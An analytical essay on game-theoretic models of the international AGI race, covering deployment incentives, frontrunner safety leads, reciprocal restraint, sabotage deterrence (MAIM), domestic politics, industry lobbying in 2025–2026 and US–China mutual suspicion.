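In a long race the final prize is far off and most of the money comes from products sold along the way. Safe developers tend to do well in such a race, but they may be more careful than is good for them as a group. Suppose each round brings in 4 for two developers to share, and precautions cost each safe developer 1, so that two safe developers keep 1 each. Unsafe developers face a 20% chance of a setback, and inspectors catch each of them half the time. Two unsafe developers would average 1.2 each, but a developer that is unsafe alone would average only 0.96, less than the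 1 it keeps by being safe, so both stay safe. Without inspections, unsafe development would spread and each would average 1.6, so in this case enforcing the safety rules makes the developers poorer.

Welfare in this result means the developers' average income. Han and colleagues report that their main findings hold when a setback also hurts the other racers, but the calculation leaves out everyone outside the race. The result is a reasonable warning against strict rules for products whose failures mainly hurt their makers. It is little help to a government facing a risk to its whole population, for which a 20% chance of disaster would be far too high.

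### Deploying at an expected loss

Tan's suicide region, in which both sides rush to deploy AGI, depends on four quantities. Let V be the value of an AGI that works, s the probability that it does, D the harm to each side if it does not, and I the cost of deploying it. If the winner takes everything, the two sides get:

First to deploy: sV − (1 − s)D − I

The other side: −(1 − s)D

Deploying first is better than coming second when V is above I/s, but it has a positive expected value only when V is above (I + (1 − s)D)/s. The suicide region lies between these two values.

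Suppose s is 0.8, I is 10 and D is 200. Each side wants to deploy first if V is above 12.5, but deployment is worthwhile in itself only if V is above 62.5. If V is 40, the first to deploy gets 32 − 40 − 10 = −18 and the other gets −40. Each side would rather lose 18 than 40, so each tries to deploy first. The difference of 22 does not depend on D, which lowers both payoffs equally.

*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (Kapelko, 2026) gives the exact condition for a suicide region to exist. The condition printed in Tan's paper does not follow from the two thresholds. If the loser gets no share of the prize, any chance of disaster creates a suicide region. Sharing the prize can eliminate the region, but the loser would need a large share, about 44% with the numbers above.

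The pressure to deploy first is greater if each country trusts itself more than its rival. Suppose a country thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%. It believes deploying first lowers the risk by 10 points, which is worth 20 when D is 200. That is more than the cost of deploying, so it would go first even if AGI were worth nothing to it. A larger D then makes it hurry more. Both countries can believe their own AGI is safer, but at least one of them must be wrong.

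Tan's comparison assumes that if one side waits, the other will deploy at once. If the rival is not ready, a country can wait without coming second and use the time to make its AGI safer. A frontrunner therefore has to judge how long it has before its rival is ready.

### Should a frontrunner spend its lead on safety?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that knows the size of its lead takes as much care over safety as it can while still finishing just ahead. The lower the enmity (E) between the rivals, the more safety a given lead allows. With a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety level is 0.3 if E is 1, 0.6 if E is 0.5, and 1 if E is 0.3. A leader can therefore become safer by extending its lead or by making defeat less frightening for its rival, for example by promising to share the benefits.

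Extra time can be very valuable. Tan assumes that each additional year of safety research achieves less than the one before. In one example, AGI is 50% likely to be safe after one year of research, 75% after two, 87.5% after three and about 94% after four. With V at 40, D at 200 and I at 10, the expected value of deploying is −30 after two years, 0 after three and 15 after four. A frontrunner sure of a two-year lead would do better to use it for safety research, out of self-interest alone. Some analysts put the American lead in AI models at a few months, which would help much less.

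In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh model two competing companies that each choose how fast to develop their AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. In the pattern they analyse, the company behind always races. The leader races until its AI is a certain distance ahead of safety knowledge, then pauses until either safety knowledge or its rival catches up. If the rival catches up first, both pause, provided their AI is not too far ahead of safety knowledge. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which summarises their results, holding back is harder to sustain when companies can hide their capabilities.

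A country has the same problem, because it can confidently use its lead to take more care only if it knows how large the lead is. It might also want its rival to know. Emery-Xu and colleagues' work suggests that a large lead is worth revealing, since a rival that sees it has little chance of winning may stop cutting corners. If the evidence isn't convincing, the result may be another missile race. Revealing a small lead is riskier, especially late in the race, because the rival learns that it could win by rushing a little.

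The leader must also consider what the laggard could deploy in the meantime. If the laggard is far behind or has little to fear from losing, it will probably wait, so the leader can be careful. A capable and desperate laggard may risk deploying early, while the leader is still testing. Stafford and colleagues point out that the leader may then deploy early too, to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

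Tan expects this danger to grow towards the end of the race. Reliable inspections would let a leader concentrate on safety while its rival was far from AGI, but the rival would also learn from them when it was about to lose, and might then deploy an unsafe system. Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States use part of its lead for safety work while AI is rapidly improving itself. A rival that could see it was losing would have the most reason to gamble during that period. The plan would be safer if the rival had nothing dangerous to deploy, or expected a large enough share of the benefits to make waiting worthwhile.

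## Can rivals hold each other back without an agreement?

Most of the models so far have each country choose only once, so neither can respond to what the other has done. In practice, a country can match its rival's restraint or threaten to stop a project it fears. Either response could hold back a government that cares only about its own country, even without a treaty.

### Restraint in return for restraint

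When two countries expect to play a prisoner's dilemma again and again, each can make its future choices depend on what the other does now. Suppose each round pays 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 1 for holding back alone. Both countries follow a rule called the grim trigger: hold back until the other races, then race for good. A country that breaks the truce gains 1 in that round and loses 1 in every later round. If δ is the weight it gives to the next round compared with this one, breaking the truce doesn't pay when

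δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

which is one half here. An impatient government has a low δ, and so does one that thinks the game may soon end.

The threat fails if both countries know which round will be the last. Nobody can punish a country for racing in the last round, so both race. They then have nothing to lose by racing in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so they race from the start. If the game has no known end, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more than it could secure against a hostile opponent, a result known as the folk theorem. Mutual restraint is one such outcome, but it isn't guaranteed, because endless racing is also an equilibrium.

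To find strategies that do well in practice, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited game theorists to submit computer programs that would play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. He reported the results in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move, won both the first tournament and a second one with 62 entries. It never scores more than the opponent it is playing, but it won overall because it scored well with programs that would cooperate in return and lost little to the rest.

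Tit-for-tat handles mistakes badly. If both players use it and one races by accident, or merely seems to, they keep punishing each other in turn. A more forgiving version would end the cycle, but a rival could exploit it by cheating now and then.

### Small steps that invite a reply

Two countries that are already racing and play tit-for-tat will go on racing. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one side break the pattern by announcing a small concession that its rival could check. It would invite a response but make the concession on schedule even if none came, and it would keep enough weapons to defend itself throughout. If the rival reciprocated, the next concession could be larger. If the rival took advantage, the first country would respond firmly but no more than it had to.

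The economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin argued in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961) that arms control does not require a treaty, because each side can restrain itself as long as the other does. Schelling had also suggested dividing a large issue into small ones, so that a side that cheated on one would gain little, and both would lose cooperation on the rest. The American and Soviet nuclear reductions of 1991 are the best-known case of this kind of reciprocal restraint.

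Sharing safety research could be a first step of this kind for AI. Rendall and colleagues think it would signal a wish to cooperate and avoid a race. It would be a weak signal, though, because a country can publish its safety methods and still race. A temporary cap on the computing power its companies use for research would be a stronger signal, because the country would be giving up more.

Schelling's method works when the parts are small, but the last part of a race to AGI may be large. If a lead of a few months decides the race, a rival could gain more by cheating once at the right moment than from all the cooperation that would have followed.

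### A repeated race that ends when someone wins

Abraham and colleagues build this problem into the repeated version of their RAND model. In each round, both countries choose whether to hold back or race. With probability p, AGI does not arrive and they play again. With probability 1 − p, it arrives, one country wins, and the game ends. If either country races, both race in every later round.

The payoffs when AGI arrives are the same as in the one-round game. The shared cost of racing is c, and G stands for the gain from racing, (0.5 − x)(A − B), which was 1.6 in the earlier example. The countries also earn income from ordinary AI in each round that ends without AGI. Each earns C if both hold back and D if both race, and a country that races alone earns F. Mutual restraint lasts if

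c + [p / (1 − p)] × (C − D) > (1 − p) × G + p × (F − D)

The left side is what a country loses by ending the truce for good. The country bears the cost c when AGI arrives, and until then its income changes from C to D. The right side is what the country gains in the round when it cheats. If AGI arrives in that round, it has a better chance of winning; otherwise, it earns extra income.

If there is no income before AGI, the condition is c > (1 − p) × G. When c is 1, the one-round game is a prisoner's dilemma, but restraint lasts in the repeated game if the chance of AGI arriving in any given round is below 62.5% (1/1.6).

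The table adds two cases with income, calculated from RAND's formula. In both, a country that races alone earns 0.8.

| Chance of AGI in each round | No income before AGI | Mutual restraint earns 0.5, a mutual race 0.4 | Mutual restraint earns 0.4, a mutual race 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Restraint lasts | Restraint lasts | Restraint fails |
| 30% | Restraint lasts | Restraint lasts | Restraint lasts |
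| 80% | Restraint fails | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

Abraham and colleagues stress that when AGI is far off, restraint can last if C is greater than D, but they don't estimate either figure. If companies earn more by releasing models faster, D could be larger than C, and a long wait for AGI would then make restraint harder to sustain, as in the last column.

The bottom row shows why the threat of punishment is weaker when an event can end the game. A country that cheats gets its prize only if AGI arrives in that round, and then there is no later round in which to punish it. The threat therefore deters cheating less as AGI seems closer.

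The chance of AGI is the same in every round of the model, but in reality it will probably rise as the technology improves. If both countries could foresee the year in which it would pass 62.5%, they would know that both would race from then on. In the year before, neither would have any future cooperation to lose, so both would race then too, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier year back to the present. Uncertainty about when AGI will arrive may therefore help to sustain restraint. None of this applies if c is greater than G, because the game is then a stag hunt, in which a country has no reason to cheat on a rival it trusts.

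### What each side has to see

A country cannot punish cheating until it notices, so each round lasts as long as detection takes. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, with no income before it arrives. If each country takes a year to detect cheating, the chance of AGI in a round is 20% and restraint lasts. If detection takes five years, the chance is 67% (1 − 0.8⁵) and restraint fails.

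False alarms can also end a truce. If an innocent country has a 5% chance of appearing to race in each round, a grim trigger has about a 40% chance of ending the truce by mistake within ten rounds.

Outsiders can count large data centres more easily than they can tell whether the people inside are skipping safety tests. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors can rely on physical measurements. Under a 1987 treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. Nobody has an equivalent test for a dangerous AI system. Two countries could therefore reciprocate limits on computing power more easily than they could reciprocate a general promise to be careful.

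### The threat of sabotage

Punishment after AGI arrives may be impossible, as Tan shows by comparing the race with a nuclear standoff. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike would destroy the enemy's weapons, I the cost of striking and D the harm from retaliation. Striking pays only if victory is worth more than

(I + (1 − π)D) / π

If I is 10, D is 200 and π is 10%, victory would have to be worth more than 1,900 to justify a first strike. Greater harm from retaliation makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's AGI race, with the same I, each side wants to deploy first if AGI is worth more than 12.5, whatever the value of D. A country can safely wait in the nuclear case because it can retaliate, but it could not retaliate against a rival whose AGI already dominated it.

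A threat to sabotage an unfinished project could fill this gap. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If the United States came close to sole control of a superintelligence, China would fear being dominated, or destroyed along with everyone else if the Americans lost control. It would therefore sabotage the project, starting with covert cyberattacks and perhaps going as far as strikes on data centres. Washington would foresee this and hold back, and Beijing would hold back for fear of American sabotage. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

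Whether the threat of sabotage deters a country depends on what the country loses if it tries and fails. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth V, rivals will stop the bid with probability m, and sabotage leaves the country K worse off than if it had never tried. The country refrains when m × K > (1 − m) × V. If V is 10 and K is 5, rivals need more than a two-thirds chance of stopping the project to deter it.

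Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND object that halting an AI programme leaves a country about as badly off as losing it to sabotage. If so, K is close to zero and a country might as well try. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a determined rival. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down, and it would have a reason to avoid the development methods most likely to provoke an attack. If it continued anyway, everyone else would know what it intended. This is a good argument that the threat would slow a race, but a weaker argument that it would prevent a race.

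### Where is the line, and who would see it crossed?

Hendrycks and colleagues most want to deter an "intelligence recursion," in which AI systems do AI research and development with no human involvement. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that studies the dangers of superintelligence, objects that AI takes over research gradually. A country could approach full automation in steps too small to justify an attack, and the last step might take only days or weeks. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that the early stages of AI improving itself are arguably already visible, given how much AI engineering now relies on coding agents. It would be hard to say when this became dangerous.

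Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections, recursive self-improvement takes months or years to produce superintelligence, and that deterrence can work without a precise threshold. American generals have said that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tested the limit by taking down the power grid. Governments could also clarify their limits by talking, perhaps through the channel that Washington and Beijing opened in September 2026. If talks failed, early, minor sabotage would serve as a warning.

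The comparison with the power grid is imperfect because a country knows when it is attacking another's grid, but AI developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do. A government might therefore cross a rival's line without realising it.

Researchers also disagree about detection. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn that developers might spread their work over many sites or move it underground. Even if a rival could see the buildings, it might misjudge what the AI inside could do. Hendrycks and Khoja think the data centres for the most advanced AI are too large and give off too much heat to put underground easily for protection against attack. They add that most AI companies guard their information so poorly that a well-resourced state could obtain it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect any such regime to be temporary, because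 better chips and algorithms will keep making dangerous projects easier to build.

MIRI also considers the plan circular. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspections, but a country may need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI would set the limits earlier, on the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power, which outsiders can observe more easily. Countries would then give up some of the benefits of advanced AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that inspections could support earlier limits. They also say that minimal forms of MAIM need no new treaty. The more stable forms they describe include verification and enforcement, so those forms would be close to an agreement between rivals.

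### Would sabotage work, and would anyone risk it?

MIRI expects sabotage to delay a project, not end it. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's nuclear programme probably damaged only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises the essay describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly. To deter a country that expects to dominate the world, a rival might have to threaten targets unrelated to AI, which would carry a much greater danger of war.

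The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney note that a 2018 American policy review left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. Suppose China sees a 30% chance that an American project will end in China's domination, and thinks sabotage would cut that to 15%. If domination is half as bad as nuclear war, that 15-point cut is worth as much to China as a 7.5-point cut in the risk of nuclear war. China should attack only if doing so would raise the risk of nuclear war by less than 7.5 points.

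Wildeford and Delaney also doubt that MAIM has the features that made nuclear deterrence work, such as knowing who attacked and being sure of striking back. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM needs neither, because sabotage stops a project from succeeding instead of punishing an attack, so it can deter even if the victim never learns who was responsible. That answers the comparison with nuclear deterrence, but the victim could still retaliate, perhaps against the wrong country.

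Hendrycks and Khoja think critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. Without agreed steps of escalation, a frightened country might begin with a large attack instead of a small one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that racing also raises the risk of war, but they expect rivals that keep threatening each other to escalate eventually. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) leaves open how escalatory an attack on AI infrastructure would be, and no past case settles the question.

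Oscar Delaney's later review for IAPS gives rough probabilities for the main steps of the argument. He puts the chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence at 70%. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that Chinese sabotage will delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that Washington will back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that all three happen. The figures are one researcher's judgements, but they show how a plausible argument can lead to an unlikely outcome when it depends on three uncertain steps. Delaney adds that even if mutual deterrence were established, it would last only if each side could verify that the other was complying.

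### Would a country go to war to stop a rival's AI?

A country starts a preventive war because it expects a rival to become much stronger. Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that AI would cause such a war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme, and both leading AI powers have nuclear weapons. But states have fought preventive wars before, and the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis. Rendall and colleagues think the danger would be greatest if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. An AI race would also raise tensions over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

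The country in the lead can try to make such a war less likely by limiting what it would do with its lead. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. This kind of restraint limits the use of power and does not require the United States to slow down. The paper presents it as self-interest, since a war with a major power would be very damaging even if America won. In RAND's terms, a believable promise would raise B, the loser's payoff, and so reduce the other side's incentive to race or attack.

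Making the promise believable is hard. A president could stake the country's reputation on it, but if the country would lose 5 by breaking it and gain 50 by dominating the world, an aggressive government would make the same promise and break it later. The officials who made it might also be replaced, or might change their minds once they had overwhelming power. Patell and Guest therefore look for steps that would make the promise difficult or impossible to break, such as building respect for other countries' sovereignty into the rules that govern an AI's behaviour. They think even these steps might need technical breakthroughs to be credible if America were certain to gain overwhelming power.

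Adversaries are unlikely to be that certain, which makes them easier to reassure. Suppose a rival thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can give one country a decisive advantage, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it, and a 50% chance that Washington would use it to destroy the rival's government. The rival then faces a 12.5% chance of being destroyed. If American promises lower the chance that Washington would use its advantage this way to 25%, the danger falls to about 6%. A rival that would go to war only over a danger above 10% would then stay at peace, even though it still had serious doubts about American intentions. The promise may not have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up needs reassurance only until it does.

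## Do governments recognise the national interest and act on it?

The models of racing, pausing and sabotage treat each country as one player that knows its payoffs and chooses its best response to a rival. Political scientists call this the unitary-actor assumption. It keeps the mathematics manageable, but presidents, ministries, legislatures and companies all influence what a government does, and their interests may differ from the country's.

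### Many players inside each country

In *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, the political scientist Graham Allison showed that treating a government as a single decision-maker can obscure the reasons for its actions. Soviet crews built their missile sites in Cuba to the layout they used at home, which helped American analysts recognise them in aerial photographs. A single planner who wanted secrecy would hardly have chosen that layout, but it makes sense as the work of an organisation following its standard procedures. Allison also described decisions as the result of bargaining among officials, who tend to want what suits their own agency.

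American policy on AI sometimes fits this description. According to ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the United States has accused China of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from American AI systems. In September 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, called for more American open-source models, which people in China could download. A single planner might have reasons for both policies, but departments with different jobs could easily produce them too.

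Stephen Krasner, another political scientist, objected in 1972 that a president appoints the heads of these agencies and can overrule them. If he is right, the leader's goals matter more than the agencies'. But leaders have to satisfy people at home as well as their counterparts abroad. Robert Putnam's *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988) calls this a two-level game. Each side has a "win-set", the range of deals that its legislature, voters and interest groups would accept. The leaders can reach a lasting agreement only where their win-sets overlap.

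Suppose we rate limits on AI from 0 (none) to 10 (a complete halt). The American government could win domestic support for any limit up to 4. The Chinese government could win domestic support only for a limit of 3 or more, because weaker limits would preserve the American lead. The two governments could then agree on a limit of 3 or 4. If lobbying lowered the American maximum to 2, they could not agree on any limit, even if a limit of 3 would make both countries better off.

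Domestic divisions can also make a deal easier to reach. At the 1978 Bonn summit, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy and the United States agreed to let its oil prices rise. In Putnam's account, each leader had allies at home who already wanted the policy and used foreign pressure to get it. An American president who wanted to slow AI down could use a Chinese commitment in the same way.

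Elections shorten the period that matters to a leader. Suppose a safety rule costs 10 this year and prevents an average of 3 in harm in each of the next ten years. The country gains 20, but a president who leaves office in two years sees a cost of 10 and a benefit of 6. Short horizons also make mutual restraint harder to sustain. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a truce lasted only if each government gave the next round at least half the weight of the present one. If the country's own weight is 0.9, but its leader has a 50% chance of losing office before the next round and cares only about rounds in office, the leader's weight is 0.45. This is below the required 0.5, so the truce breaks down.

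Companies are also better organised than the public. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Suppose a rule costs five companies $1 billion each and saves 300 million people $50 each. The country gains a net $10 billion. Each company would spend heavily to block the rule, but few people would write to their representative over $50.

Pressures like these can change a leader's payoffs so that the leader faces a different game from the country. The top row below repeats the stag hunt payoffs. In the other rows, the leader either gains an extra 1.5 for racing, perhaps from donors or from voters who admire strength, or loses 1.5 for racing, perhaps because voters fear AI.

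| Whose payoffs | R | T | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The country's | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Stag hunt |
| A leader who gains support by racing | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| A leader who loses support by racing | 4 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Harmony game |

A leader will race if racing gains support and hold back if it loses support, regardless of what the rival does. This goes against the national interest when the leader races although the rival is certain to hold back, or holds back although the rival is certain to race.

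### Free-riding or domestic conflict?

Researchers have argued about a similar question in climate policy, where the standard explanation for weak action is free-riding, in which each country hopes to benefit from the others' cuts. *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (Aklin and Mildenberger 2018, final version 2020) reviewed statistics, archives and interviews with political elites, and found the evidence for free-riding weak compared with the theory's influence. Governments had adopted climate policies regardless of what other countries did, and with or without a treaty. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that the main conflict is within each country, between groups that would gain from a climate policy and groups that would lose.

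Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023), in *Global Climate Policy and Collective Action*, replied that the standard models don't predict what Aklin and Mildenberger tested for, namely that countries will match each other's policies or do nothing without an agreement. Suppose a tonne of emissions does $20 of harm in one country and $100 worldwide. That country gains from every cut that costs it less than $20 a tonne, whatever other countries do, so it acts without a treaty. It still free-rides, because it refuses the cuts that would cost between $20 and $100. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) maintained in a rejoinder, *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*, that the evidence was still missing.

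Both explanations could be true, since a country can free-ride on others while its own citizens fight over who pays. The reply still matters for AI, because a government that passes an AI law without a treaty may have taken only the steps that required little sacrifice. Such a law does not show that self-interest is enough. Climate policy also differs from an AI race because a country that cuts its emissions is unlikely to give a rival the means to dominate it. Domestic conflict may therefore explain rules for AI products better than it explains limits on AGI.

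### What the AI industry spends on politics

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that Washington lobbyists received a record sum of almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025. Spending kept rising in 2026. Issue One's *Big Tech Injects Huge Sums Into Influence Operations* (2026) puts spending by 11 technology companies at $20 million in the first three months, some of it on other subjects, such as social media. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and the chip designer Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying from July to September, 61% more than a year earlier. By then, members of Congress had introduced at least 99 bills on AI, about half of them meant to reduce harms.

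The industry also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to super PACs, which can spend unlimited amounts on elections, and to groups that do not name their donors. Not all of this money was spent on campaigns. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

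The industry was divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a network funded largely by the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, wants light regulation and a single national standard. Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic also lobbies on AI safety standards and export controls, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The head of one AI safety group therefore exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation."

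The biggest fight was a Democratic primary in New York. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who had co-written the state's AI safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost, but the winner had also campaigned on AI safety, which undercuts the idea that voters wanted less regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). In South Carolina's general election, two super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million supporting a Republican whose opponent called her "Data Center Darline", and she lost. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

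The industry seems to have noticed. Shortly before the election, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In October, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Political spending may bring influence even when the candidates it supports lose. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) explains that cryptocurrency super PACs spend money on candidates who are already sure to win, to reward their loyalty, and that much of the PACs' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them. AI companies could gain influence in the same way, and they could afford to spend far more. The $130 million spent on lobbying in 2025 is about 0.02% of the $650 billion that four American companies plan to invest in 2026. But these totals measure the companies'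 effort rather than their effect on policy. Showing that lobbying had turned policy against the national interest would require evidence that a rule would have passed without the lobbying and that the country would have been better off with the rule.

### Has fear of AI risen enough?

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% said AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll the month before, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A 2023 YouGov poll found 43% at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction. The questions differ, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

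Researchers know less about what officials think. Sophia Hatz and colleagues surveyed local officials in the United States in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI, and many felt too poorly informed to make decisions about it. But national leaders, not local officials, decide whether a country races to AGI. The main evidence of what those leaders think is their public statements, which they may make for effect.

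Roussel and colleagues argue that since 2023 governments, experts and the public have come to see losing control of AI as more damaging, so a self-interested moratorium could be closer than people assume. They point to a March 2023 open letter, with more than 30,000 signatures, that called for a six-month pause, and to a statement two months later that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. That October, President Biden ordered AI developers to share safety test results with the government. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on AI risks at a British summit in November, and in May 2024 ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes.

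Almost all of this happened before the middle of 2024. In January 2025 President Trump rescinded Biden's order, calling its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. If the order is evidence of how much danger Biden's government saw, its repeal is evidence that Trump's saw less. Institutes are also cheap to set up, so a government can fund one without being willing to give up anything in a race.

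Public fear has probably kept growing, and the company leaders who called for restraint in 2026 added to the evidence. Whether this brings a moratorium closer also depends on how much governments think they would gain by winning. Roussel and colleagues say their conclusion assumes that the other variables stay constant, but Trump's remark that whoever wins with AI "wins" suggests that the perceived prize is large and may be growing.

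In their model's earlier example of two equal countries with σ at 0.1, a mutual pause was stable only if the cost of losing control, C, exceeded 0.81 when the winner's advantage was 0.7, or 1.59 when the winner took everything. If C rose from 1 to 1.5 while governments went from expecting an advantage of 0.7 to expecting the winner to take everything, they would fear a catastrophe more than before, but a mutual pause would no longer be stable. Polls about danger therefore cannot settle the question without evidence of how much governments think the winner would gain.

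### Does talk of a race weaken regulation?

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that politicians and companies use the language of a race to fight regulation. It says that there are several reasonable views on how to regulate AI, but once people treat leadership in AI as a matter of national survival, anything but lenient rules seems unpatriotic. The article calls the resulting policy the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which a country drops the rules in order to win and plans to "tidy up later."

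Its examples come mostly from Washington. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it, "not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations." OpenAI told the government that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for a federal law to override state rules on the most advanced models. Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 Senate hearing included a warning that breaking up Facebook would strengthen Chinese companies. In China, regulators dropped a general licensing requirement from their 2023 rules on generative AI but kept strict controls on content. The Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because outsiders cannot see how officials in Beijing reach their decisions.

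According to the article, giving up regulation makes strategic sense only if a lead lasts, rules slow development a lot, and arriving first brings more security than hasty deployment takes away. In RAND's model, these conditions correspond respectively to the winner's advantage, the amount that racing adds to a country's chance of winning, and the shared cost, c. In the earlier example, the gain from racing was 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If fading leads halve the winner's advantage, and dropping the rules adds only 5 percentage points to the chance of winning, the gain is 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. A cost of 1 would then turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

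There is good evidence that leads in existing models fade. On a public ranking in which users compare chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025, although American private investment in AI in 2024 was almost 12 times China's. The evidence that rules slow companies only a little is less direct, since much of the research concerns environmental regulation. That evidence also applies to rules such as safety tests and disclosure, not to limits on development, which are meant to slow companies down.

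It is harder to show that the language causes the weak regulation. Companies that dislike a rule would oppose it anyway, perhaps with different arguments. The race argument also does not always persuade lawmakers. In 2025, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but Congress did not enact the ban.

Those who favour racing can answer that the contest is real. The United States restricts China's access to advanced chips, American companies are trying to stay ahead with more computing power, and China is trying to spread its cheaper open-source models worldwide. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* does not deny that AI creates national security problems, and questions only whether deregulation solves them. Amodei told Congress in 2023 that an American pause would hand power to adversaries. In 2026 he called for a slower pace but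 still wanted to keep the most advanced chips from China. Someone can believe the rivalry is real and still favour limits, because whether racing is worthwhile depends on the prize and the danger.

### Washington and Beijing blame each other

In the week before the September 2026 summit, the American and Chinese governments each saw the other as the problem, according to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. Trump said stronger regulation could let China overtake the United States. Washington accused China of taking capabilities from American models, and Beijing accused Washington of holding back Chinese companies to build a "monopoly of the AI industry."

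Amodei's call for a slowdown got a similar response. He wrote that global pacing would require cooperation with China, but also that the United States should slow China's progress. China's foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition," and the state-run *Global Times* called the essay a Cold War playbook. The essay did propose to hold China back, but a reader in Beijing who saw only that part would have missed an influential American arguing that his own country's companies should slow down.

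Robert Jervis's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) describes two mistakes that make such quarrels worse. Leaders tend to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious, so they interpret a rival's fear as hostility. They also tend to see the rival as more united and calculating than it is, in effect treating it as a unitary actor. For example, American officials know how divided Washington is over AI, but may take an article in a Chinese newspaper as the plan of the whole Chinese state.

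Leaders' public statements also reach both their own voters and rival governments. When Trump wrote that "We are leading China, and all others," he may have meant to reassure American voters, but officials in Beijing could read it as a sign that he would never slow down. In the stag hunt from the opening section, a country should hold back only if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. If two governments would each hold back if the other did, but each sees only a 40% chance that the other will, both will race. Each will then take the other's decision to race as proof that its own estimate was right.

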